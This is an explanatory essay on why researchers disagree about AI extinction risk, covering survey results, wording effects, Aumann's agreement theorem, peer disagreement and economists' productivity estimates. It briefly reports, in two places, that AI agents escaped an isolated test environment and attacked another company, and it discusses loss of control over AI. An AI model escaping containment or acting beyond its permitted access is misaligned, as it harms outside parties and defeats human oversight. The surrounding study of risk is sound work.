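# Can researchers from different disciplines agree about AI risk?

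## Who disagrees about AI risk, and by how much

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large harm to humanity. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and professional forecasters all study it, and their estimates differ widely. They disagree most visibly about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some informed people put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe below 1%, while others put it at about 50%.

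### What people fear

The most familiar worry is misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a virus with the help of an AI system, or a state using one to break into another state's power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Economic and political upheaval could happen without malicious use or a malfunction, if AI took over so much paid work, or gave a few companies or rulers so much power, that existing institutions failed. The categories overlap. For example, an autocrat's use of AI to watch a whole population is both misuse and a form of political upheaval.

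*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions.

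The threshold for "catastrophic" is low here. GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) sets it at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, and a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The researchers also warn against adding the probabilities together, because the categories overlap. None of these figures is comparable to an estimate of extinction risk.

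Assessing the claim that humanity will lose control of AI this century, with disastrous results, requires knowledge from several disciplines. Computer scientists can say something about what AI systems will be able to do and whether they will behave as their makers want. Economics is more relevant to how quickly firms and armies will hand real work to these systems. Political scientists and lawyers know more about whether regulators would notice trouble in time and act on it. Philosophers can help decide which outcomes count as disastrous and how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against large and likely benefits. A mistake on any of these questions can make the final estimate wrong. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical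 factors.

### How to read the numbers

Estimates of AI risk are subjective probabilities, numbers between 0% and 100% that express how strongly a person expects something. They cannot be calculated from past frequencies, as an insurer's estimates of house fires can, because there is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance means, roughly, that it would surprise them as much as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities without either having made an arithmetic error.

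Researchers usually summarise such answers with the median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest. A few high answers affect the mean, or ordinary average, much more than the median. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is almost 24%. The quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking.

An estimate that goes from 5% to 10% has risen by 5 percentage points, or by 100 percent. The distinction matters whenever someone claims that two camps have moved closer together. People at 1% and 25% are 24 percentage points apart, and so are people at 51% and 75%, but hardly anyone would call those disagreements equally large. The odds differ 33-fold in the first pair (1 to 99 versus 1 to 3) and less than threefold in the second.

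Domain experts and superforecasters appear throughout the research. Domain experts take part because they know a subject, such as AI or economics. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on questions settled within months or a few years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

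### The spread among AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

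Respondents gave their probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but no longer have a say in what happens to them. The median of the 1,489 answers was 10% and the mean was about 18%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same figures. The commentator Richard Hanania puts the quartiles at 1%, 10% and 25%. Portfolio's counts support the upper two, since 51% of respondents answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more. The counts don't cover the bottom of the range, so the 1% figure depends on Hanania's account of the survey's chart.

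If that figure is right, a quarter of these researchers think the chance is 1% or less and another quarter think it is 25% or more. They publish at the same conferences and presumably read many of the same papers, so differences between disciplines cannot fully explain their disagreement.

Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which leaves an outsider with no consensus to rely on. Grace, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, draws a more modest lesson from the earlier survey rounds. She says the answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, though she does not treat the numbers as reliable forecasts. Her reading seems safer, because it requires only that many researchers take the danger seriously, not that any of them has the probability right.

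The answers are also nearly two years old, and much has happened since. In July 2026, as SMARTmania recounts, AI agents from OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Several researchers from the leading laboratories have since made their own estimates public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade.
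- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no time span attached.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, on the assumption that neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown arrives.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon but gives no number. These statements cannot be ranked on a single scale. Williams's 70% is a conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened, so he could expect regulation and still stand by that figure. People who volunteer a figure in public are also not a representative sample of their colleagues.

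An audience can differ even more from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, while AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who choose to attend an evening event on AI and extinction are an unusual group, and the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered bands instead of a free answer.

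### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts tests for such effects on purpose. It assigns respondents at random to one of three versions of the extinction question, and it gives everyone a further question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

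| What respondents estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

The median in the second row is twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to picture. However, 51% of one group answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of the other, a difference small enough for chance to explain. Because people like round numbers, many answers are at 5% and 10%, and a small shift can move the median from one to the other.

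The same caution applies to change over time. Researchers became somewhat more worried between 2023 and December 2024, but not twice as worried, even though the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The last row of the table comes from a question with a different format, in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, a little over half the mean on the general extinction question. It may have been lower because respondents had to leave room for the good outcomes.

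Questions about dates produced much larger effects. In the 2024 round, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042, but the date for the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2098. The gap has appeared in every round, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They note that the question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, and that only the question about high-level machine intelligence was asked with the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. The direction of the question also matters. In 2023, respondents who named the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

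The study of the 2022 tournament reports a more troubling result. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower. If people answer this way when they have a feel for small numbers, a survey median of 5% might mean very little. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who have not. It also knows of no replication of the result. The reply is reasonable, but it does not show which of the two formats better reflects what people believe.

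It is also unclear what the respondents had in mind. The question's wording covers both extinction and disempowerment, and some people commented that they were thinking of outcomes other than extinction. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can think a disaster fairly possible and still worry more about deepfakes.

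A common objection to the AI Impacts surveys is that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Only a tenth of those invited did so in the latest round. AI Impacts responds that its invitations do not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but the last point is hard to dismiss. The sample probably also includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its addresses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

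### Three things called agreement

People agree on the probability only if they give about the same number to the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions. Two people who both say "10%" may be estimating the risk of different catastrophes over different periods. Matching the conditions is the difficult part, as the estimates from the laboratories show.

People can also agree on why they disagree. An economist and a computer scientist might both say that their estimates differ only because they disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI. They would still give different estimates, but each would know what evidence should change theirs. AI researchers had no such shared explanation in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of those who responded, 55% answered "almost entirely"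 or "to a large extent", 29% "somewhat", and the rest "not much" or "hardly at all".

People can agree on what to do about AI risk without agreeing on its probability. A reader commenting on Hanania's post argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, since either is far too high. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety, although their estimates of the chance of catastrophe varied widely. They disagreed about speed. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. These totals do not show whether the researchers who wanted slower progress also gave the high estimates of catastrophe.

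## When informed people can reasonably go on disagreeing

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain conditions, two well-informed people who hear each other out and respect each other's judgement cannot end up at 1% and 25% unless at least one of them has made a mistake. Much of the later debate is about whether real people meet those conditions, and whether anything is wrong with them if they don't.

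### Aumann's theorem

Aumann considers two people who each estimate the probability of some event. They have a common prior, meaning they would give everything the same probability if they had the same information. This is different from what people usually mean by a prior. An economist's prior before reading a new study of AI already reflects years of training, whereas the prior Aumann describes excludes everything the economist has ever learned.

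Both people also follow Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Finally, their estimates are common knowledge, which means each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two people who tell each other their estimates, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them. If all three conditions hold, the estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different information.

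In the proof, common knowledge between two people, Ruth and Peter, narrows the world down to a set of possible situations, and both know that the real one is in that set. Ruth's information would lead her to the same estimate in each of these situations, so the event's average probability across the whole set must equal her estimate. The same is true for Peter. Because they share a prior, which gives the event only one probability across the set, their estimates must be the same.

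Common knowledge requires more than two people knowing each other's estimates, as Aumann shows with an example of four equally likely possibilities. These can be pictured as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and a 1 or a 4 wins a prize. Ruth learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 and 2) or the upper pair (3 and 4), and Peter learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ruth puts the chance of a prize at 1/2, while Peter, who has three cards left to consider, puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they can still disagree because Peter doesn't know whether Ruth knows his. For all he knows, the card is the 3. Ruth would then have to allow for the 4, and if it were the 4, Peter would be certain that the card wins.

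The disagreement disappears once they talk. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior and a finite number of possibilities to consider will reach agreement simply by announcing their estimates in turn and revising them. With the cards it goes like this:

1. Ruth announces 1/2. Peter learns nothing, since she would have said so with either pair.
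2. Peter announces 1/3, which makes it public that the card is not the 4.
3. Ruth announces 1/2 again. If she had seen the upper pair, she would now know that the card was the 3 and would have announced 0.
4. Peter concludes that the card is the 1 or the 2, and he moves to 1/2.

Ruth never told Peter which pair she had seen. He inferred it when she stuck to her number. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that this is very different from haggling, because each person treats the other's estimate as a clue to evidence they have not seen. Their final estimate can also fall outside the range of their starting estimates. In one of the review's examples, two people separately see a coin land heads and are each 90% sure that it is biased towards heads. Neither knows whether the other saw the same toss. Once they compare estimates, both should be about 94% sure.

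The estimate two people agree on in this way can also differ from the one they would reach if they shared all their evidence. Suppose each rolls a die in private and both estimate the chance that the results match. They agree on 1/6 from the start and have no reason to revise it, even if both rolled a 6. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. They also show that agreement can take any number of rounds, with both people repeating the same conflicting estimates until they agree in the last one.

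*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) goes further, showing that almost any finite exchange of estimates, however odd, could be the beginning of a rational conversation. In an example from the paper, both people announce 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. The exception is that if one person claims to be 100% certain, the other must agree at once. So we can't conclude from the transcript of a long and fruitless debate about AI alone that either party is irrational.

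### Do the conditions hold for AI risk?

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews how later researchers have relaxed Aumann's requirement of common knowledge. Two people need not know each other's exact estimates, as long as it is common knowledge whose is higher. In a larger group, common knowledge of a single summary figure is enough if that figure, like the mean, rises whenever anyone's estimate rises. If all the respondents to an AI Impacts survey had known the published mean, known that the others knew it, and so on, and had met Aumann's other conditions, they could not have gone on disagreeing.

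Informed people can reasonably go on disagreeing if they are unsure whether the other person is sincere or means the same thing, but a small doubt justifies only a small disagreement. On AI risk these doubts can be large, because even people who answer the same survey question may have different events in mind.

Cowen and Hanson also cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on how long an honest exchange would have to be. After two people who meet the conditions exchange about a thousand bits, equivalent to a thousand yes-or-no answers, they have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10 percentage points.

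It is harder to assume that people update their beliefs as Bayesians. A Bayesian would give the same probability whatever the format of the question, but estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament varied greatly with the format. Aumann suggests that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases. Cowen and Hanson reply that people need not be fully rational. A person could treat their own hunches as data and correct for the likely bias in them, as a sensible chief executive discounts reports from overoptimistic staff. That is good advice for modest biases, but it gives little help when the format changes estimates a millionfold and nobody knows which format produces the better estimate.

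The common prior is the weakest of the three conditions. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds it plausible that scientists with a similar education share priors about their own area of research. By the same reasoning, economists and computer scientists probably don't share priors about AI. But differences in training can't explain all of the disagreement, because AI researchers also disagree widely among themselves.

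Lederman also shows that sharing a prior is not enough. Aumann's proof tacitly assumes that people have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that everyone updates correctly on true information. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, update correctly and have common knowledge of each other's estimates, yet their estimates differ because one of these background assumptions is not common knowledge. Real researchers plainly lack this common knowledge too. A computer scientist who hears a colleague say 1% can only guess what the colleague would have said before seeing any evidence.

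### Whether lasting disagreement is a fault

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson think that most people who disagree are breaking rules they expect others to follow. In their example, John and Mary see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. Both glimpses could be wrong, and Mary has no good reason to trust hers more just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, they both have a reason to favour her version.

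Suppose now that John says the car was six years old and Mary says three. If both were rational and had common priors, Mary could not predict whether John's next estimate would be above or below three, because it would take full account of hers. In real life she can usually predict that he will still say more than three. This is consistent with what Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found about single conversations, because any one stubborn exchange might be rational. But if people can reliably predict, over many exchanges, whether their opponents' next estimates will be higher or lower than their own, the opponents are ignoring information.

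Cowen and Hanson explain the pattern by self-favouring priors, meaning that people believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise this habit in others, so Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest. They mean that people deceive themselves about how little supports their confidence, not that they lie, and that most people do not seek only the truth when they form beliefs. Many academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or risk paralysing self-doubt.

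Two years later, Hanson added a more formal argument in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (2006), which starts from the idea that people can ask what produced their priors. It shows that someone who keeps a different prior from everyone else must believe that their own prior had a special origin. They must believe that their prior would have been different if the facts had been different, and that variations in other people's priors have no such connection to the facts. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson gives an example. If you learned that someone had just put a probe into your brain and changed your prior at random, you would want to undo the change.

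An economist faces a milder version of the problem if she would have been far more worried about AI had she happened to study computer science. She needs a reason to think that studying economics made her view more accurate, and she may have one, such as what it taught her about earlier technologies. But that is information she can share, so it isn't strictly a difference in priors.

Many philosophers and economists hold that rational people can start from different priors. Some compare a prior to a taste, which nobody can get wrong. That goes too far, because without limits on priors a person could rationally believe almost anything. A more moderate position is that some priors are unreasonable, but evidence and logic do not identify a single correct one. This position is more plausible for the risk of AI catastrophe than for the risk of house fires.

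As Lederman recounts, the economist Stephen Morris used Aumann's theorem to argue against its assumption of common priors. He reasoned that rational people with common priors could never publicly disagree, but careful scientists and jurors do so all the time, so the assumption must be wrong. Aumann conceded that his result might count as evidence against common priors, though not conclusive evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the assumption "problematic" and observes that disagreements about whether to go ahead with a project often persist after full briefings and joint deliberation.

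Cowen and Hanson's argument works better as a warning than as a diagnosis. They rely on broad claims about how people argue, some of which they admit may be wrong. Also, someone who thinks history is a poor guide to AI is not claiming to be cleverer than someone who thinks it is a good one. Still, they would ask why she remains just as sure after meeting an equally able person who disagrees, and it would be a weak answer to say that her prior is different.

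### When priors differ

Differences in priors can have surprising effects even when people handle new evidence the same way. These effects are easiest to see when beliefs are expressed as odds. A person updates by multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A sceptic might give an AI catastrophe this century a 0.1% chance, while a worried researcher gives it 20%. Both then see evidence that they agree is five times likelier if the risk is real than if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by five. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%, and the researcher's go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%. Neither has been stubborn, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

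The table continues the example with further pieces of evidence of the same strength, each independent of the others.

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Worried researcher | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 55.6% | 55.1 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 86.2% | 83.8 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 96.9% | 85.8 |
| 4 | 38.5% | 99.4% | 60.9 |
| 5 | 75.8% | 99.9% | 24.1 |
| 6 | 94.0% | almost 100% | 6.0 |

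In every row the researcher's odds are about 250 times the sceptic's, so the two never converge in odds, even though the gap in percentage points first widens and then almost closes. Reassuring evidence narrows that gap from the start. If both see evidence that is five times less likely if the risk is real than if it isn't, the sceptic falls to 0.02% and the researcher to 4.8%, which leaves them less than 5 points apart. They are closer only because both saw the same reassuring evidence, though an observer might think the debate had brought them together.

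The two measures of convergence are useful for different purposes. A change in the odds ratio shows whether two people have responded differently to what they heard. The gap in percentage points matters more for decisions, because the harm a person expects is proportional to the probability they assign. A study that reports only one measure can easily mislead readers.

So far the two have agreed about what the evidence shows, but on AI they often don't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The worried researcher may think such an attack is five times as likely in a world where people are going to lose control of AI as in one where they aren't. The sceptic may think it shows failures coming to light early, while people can still fix them, and so consider it only half as likely in a world where people are going to lose control. The researcher's estimate again rises to 56%, but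 the sceptic's now falls to 0.05%. The gap between their odds grows from a factor of 250 to a factor of 2,500.

They could have ended up disagreeing even from the same starting point. If both had begun at 5%, the same incident would have left one at 21% and the other at 2.6%. More evidence would not necessarily help, because people who are uncertain how to interpret what they see can watch the same endless series of events and never agree. In that situation it makes more sense to argue about the likelihood ratio, by asking what each would have expected to see if the other were right, than to swap more examples.

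### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers usually ask, without assuming anything about common priors, what a person should do on learning that an epistemic peer disagrees. An epistemic peer is someone about equally likely to be right on the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers began to study this rigorously only in the 21st century.

David Christensen, who defends a conciliatory view, imagines two friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. In his view, each should become much less confident. The friend who got $43 can't use that answer to conclude that the other made a mistake, because the calculation behind it is what is in doubt.

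In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion counts for as much as one's own. He argues that denying it leads to an absurd result. Someone who disagreed with a peer about a hundred horse races, and never found out who won, could favour her own verdict each time and conclude from the accumulated disagreements alone that she was the better judge.

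Thomas Kelly objects that giving a peer's opinion equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 20%, and one person reads it correctly while a peer misreads it and says 80%. Splitting the difference takes both to 50%, as if the correct reading had no advantage. On Kelly's steadfast view, the person who reasoned well can justifiably stay closer to their original estimate, though he came to accept that a peer's opinion is some evidence. But misreading evidence feels the same as reading it correctly, so even if Kelly is right about which belief is justified, people on both sides of the AI debate will think they are the ones who reasoned well.

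The equal weight view has problems too. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that some epistemic peers of its supporters reject it, so its supporters have to become less confident in it. It is also unclear what splitting the difference means. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, but their midpoint in odds, where each person would change their odds by the same factor, is about 1.6%. Two people who agree to split the difference could therefore still choose estimates that differ sixfold. The coin example shows that the midpoint can be wrong, because two people who are each 90% confident based on partly separate evidence should both become more confident.

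A more practical problem for AI risk is deciding who counts as a peer, because few people are expert in more than one of the disciplines involved. An economist and a computer scientist may be equally reliable overall but far from equal on any particular part of the question. Elga's view allows for this because it also covers people who are better or worse judges than oneself.

That suggests each researcher should defer to the other on the parts of the question the other knows better. Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophe requires three things: very capable AI arrives, it has dangerous goals, and institutions fail to contain it. The economist gives these probabilities of 30%, 5% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, which multiply to 0.3%. The computer scientist gives 80%, 30% and 50%, which multiply to 12%. If both accept the computer scientist's figures for the first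 two steps and the economist's for the last, they arrive at 4.8%. Averaging their overall estimates would give about 6%, but it would give each person's guesses about the other's subject as much weight as their expert judgement.

Deferring to experts works only if researchers agree on who is the expert on what. Whether AI will greatly speed up its own development, for example, depends on both computer science and economics, so researchers in either field could claim to be the experts. Deferring to superforecasters is also difficult, because their record of accuracy covers only short-range questions. Two people can settle whose eyesight is better by seeing who wears glasses, but researchers have no similar way to settle who is better at predicting human extinction, because nobody has a track record on it.

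Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected moral questions. Because of those other disagreements, neither has reason to consider the other as likely as herself to be right about abortion, however intelligent she thinks the other is. Elga uses the example to show that the equal weight view does not require people to suspend judgement about everything controversial. The same reasoning may apply to people who disagree about AI and also about economic growth, human institutions and the value of theoretical arguments. But it is dangerously convenient, because it lets people listen less to others the more they disagree with them, which Cowen and Hanson would call a self-favouring prior.

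### Deep disagreement

In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that rational argument cannot settle some disputes, though persuasion might. Ordinary argument works because people share a background of beliefs and ways of resolving differences. The friends with the restaurant bill, for example, will both accept what a calculator shows. In what Fogelin called a deep disagreement, the parties share too little of this background. They may be intelligent, unbiased and well informed, and each may argue consistently, but a reason one offers does not count as a reason for the other. Fogelin's examples included abortion, where people disagree about what gives a being moral standing and not just about the biology.

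A deep disagreement is harder to resolve than a difference in priors. The sceptic and the worried researcher in the table could agree on how much the next piece of evidence should count, and enough evidence would have brought their estimates close together. People who have different standards of argument may not agree that something is evidence at all. If one person will not raise their estimate without an experiment or a historical precedent, and another thinks that a valid argument from plausible premises is enough, a new theoretical argument about AI will change only the second person's estimate. Waiting for an experiment is not a neutral compromise, because the worried person may believe that a decisive experiment would come too late.

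Critics of Fogelin reply that people who disagree on fundamentals usually share enough to make progress on particular points. Much of the dispute about AI risk looks like this. Both sides accept arithmetic, controlled experiments and most published facts about current systems, and each can describe a world in which the other is right. Cowen and Hanson treat a dispute as factual, and so covered by the theory of disagreement, when both sides can describe such a world.

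Researchers disagree most deeply about how much weight to give an argument about unprecedented systems before anyone can test it. Even then, two researchers on opposite sides can sometimes name an observation, perhaps a few years away, that both would accept as a test. If they cannot, more arguments of the kind that one side already discounts are unlikely to bring them closer.

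## How economists argue about AI risk

Economists rarely give much weight to an argument until someone has turned it into a model, a simplified picture of the world with explicit assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them mathematically. They then calibrate the model, choosing its numbers to match measured data such as wages or past growth. If someone claims that AI will soon do most office work, an economist will want to know which tasks it will do, how much it will save on each, and where those figures come from.

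Economists also pay attention to incentives and bottlenecks. Even if software can do accounts, a firm won't replace its accountants unless the software saves more than it costs to install and supervise. A bottleneck is a slow step that holds up everything else. If a drug takes one year to design and nine to test, an AI that designs drugs instantly shortens the whole process by only 10%. Economists also compare AI with earlier technologies. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, for example, have noted that growth could slow at first while firms reorganise around AI, much as it did with electricity and information technology.

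These methods work best when the future resembles something people have already measured, and economists disagree about whether a future with advanced AI will.

### Acemoglu's productivity estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, is the most prominent sceptic about AI's economic effects. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and applies a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

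productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

According to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu expects firms to find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 14%, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%.

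Acemoglu's April 2024 draft estimated that the productivity gain from AI would be no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He then cut the ten-year figure to about 0.55%, because the early studies of AI at work had measured easy tasks with a clear right answer. Harder tasks depend more on context and often have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from.

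Other researchers have used the same framework and reached much higher figures. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) recalculated Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence, and made a separate estimate by comparing AI with past technological revolutions. Three economists at the OECD also began with Acemoglu's method; the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces their abstract in *奇跡か伝説か?*. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, worked from records of how people use Claude.

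| Estimate | Basis | Added productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks affected times cost saving | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| OECD economists | Acemoglu's method, extended | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Comparison with past technological revolutions | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Records of how people use Claude | 0.7 to 1.8 |

The highest figure is about 30 times Acemoglu's lowest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number, but that can't explain why the OECD economists also reached an estimate several times his. The formula makes the disagreement manageable, because anyone who rejects the result has to say whether AI will affect more tasks or save more on each. Firms' accounts will eventually provide evidence on both.

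Two objections concern what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises him for giving only one sentence to AI's effect on scientific research, which he dismisses because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. That effect may matter more than all the others combined, because discoveries can speed up further discoveries. The formula also leaves out how much AI may keep improving after it takes over a task. In an analysis of past automation, Jones and Tonetti find that if firms switch a task from people to machines as soon as the costs are equal, the switch produces no productivity growth at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers do. If AI follows that pattern, savings measured in its first years will be a poor guide to savings a decade later.

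Acemoglu has changed his mind only slightly. In July 2026 he told Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, that models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but that the applications firms need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". He said he would raise his numbers "a little bit, but not radically". He added that AI agents might change this within two or three years if they made it easy to build products that small firms could buy off the shelf.

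Cowen pointed to the computer boom of the late 1990s, when productivity growth rose by at least half a percentage point, and said he would be shocked if AI did less. Acemoglu replied that the boom followed about 20 years of investment, and that growth over the whole period from 1980 to 2008 was not especially fast. He expects AI to follow the same course, with one or two very good years in an otherwise ordinary decade. Cowen's reference class was the boom years, while Acemoglu's included the long wait before them.

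None of this is an estimate of AI risk, because a technology that adds little to the economy could still threaten humanity. An AI system could, for example, help someone design a virus while adding almost nothing to GDP. Acemoglu's estimate also depends on AGI not arriving within the period it covers. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. In an article for Fortune (2024), he had already dismissed the idea of rapid progress towards machines that can do everything people can. A researcher who expects such machines by 2030 could therefore accept his formula but reject his result.

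Acemoglu does worry about economic and political upheaval. He told Lichtenberg that if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs, history suggests that revolutions would follow, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on governing AI. In the conversation with Cowen he also worried that AI would concentrate power in a few companies. Economists too have to rely on subjective probabilities when they lack data. Acemoglu admitted that he was "just making it up" when he gave roughly a 30% chance that competition would keep the makers of the main models from taking most of the profits.

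### The case for explosive growth

Some economists use standard growth theory to argue that AI could make the economy grow many times faster. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) cites Trammell and Korinek's 2020 survey and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review among the works that explore what happens once machines can produce new ideas. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes an October 2025 talk at Stanford in which Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, set out the growth argument.

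The argument starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. For most of history, more output meant more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth gradually sped up. This loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since then the labour force has not grown with the economy, and growth has settled at about 2% to 3% a year. If AI could do people's work, though, firms could spend their extra output on more AI workers, and the loop would start again.

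A simplified model shows why that matters. In it, output is Y = A × K, where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. If society reinvests a share s of its output and no machines wear out, the stock grows at the rate s × A. With s at 20% and A at 0.5, the economy grows by 10% a year. If the AI workers then make discoveries that double A, it grows by 20% a year. Today, machines need people to run them, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before.

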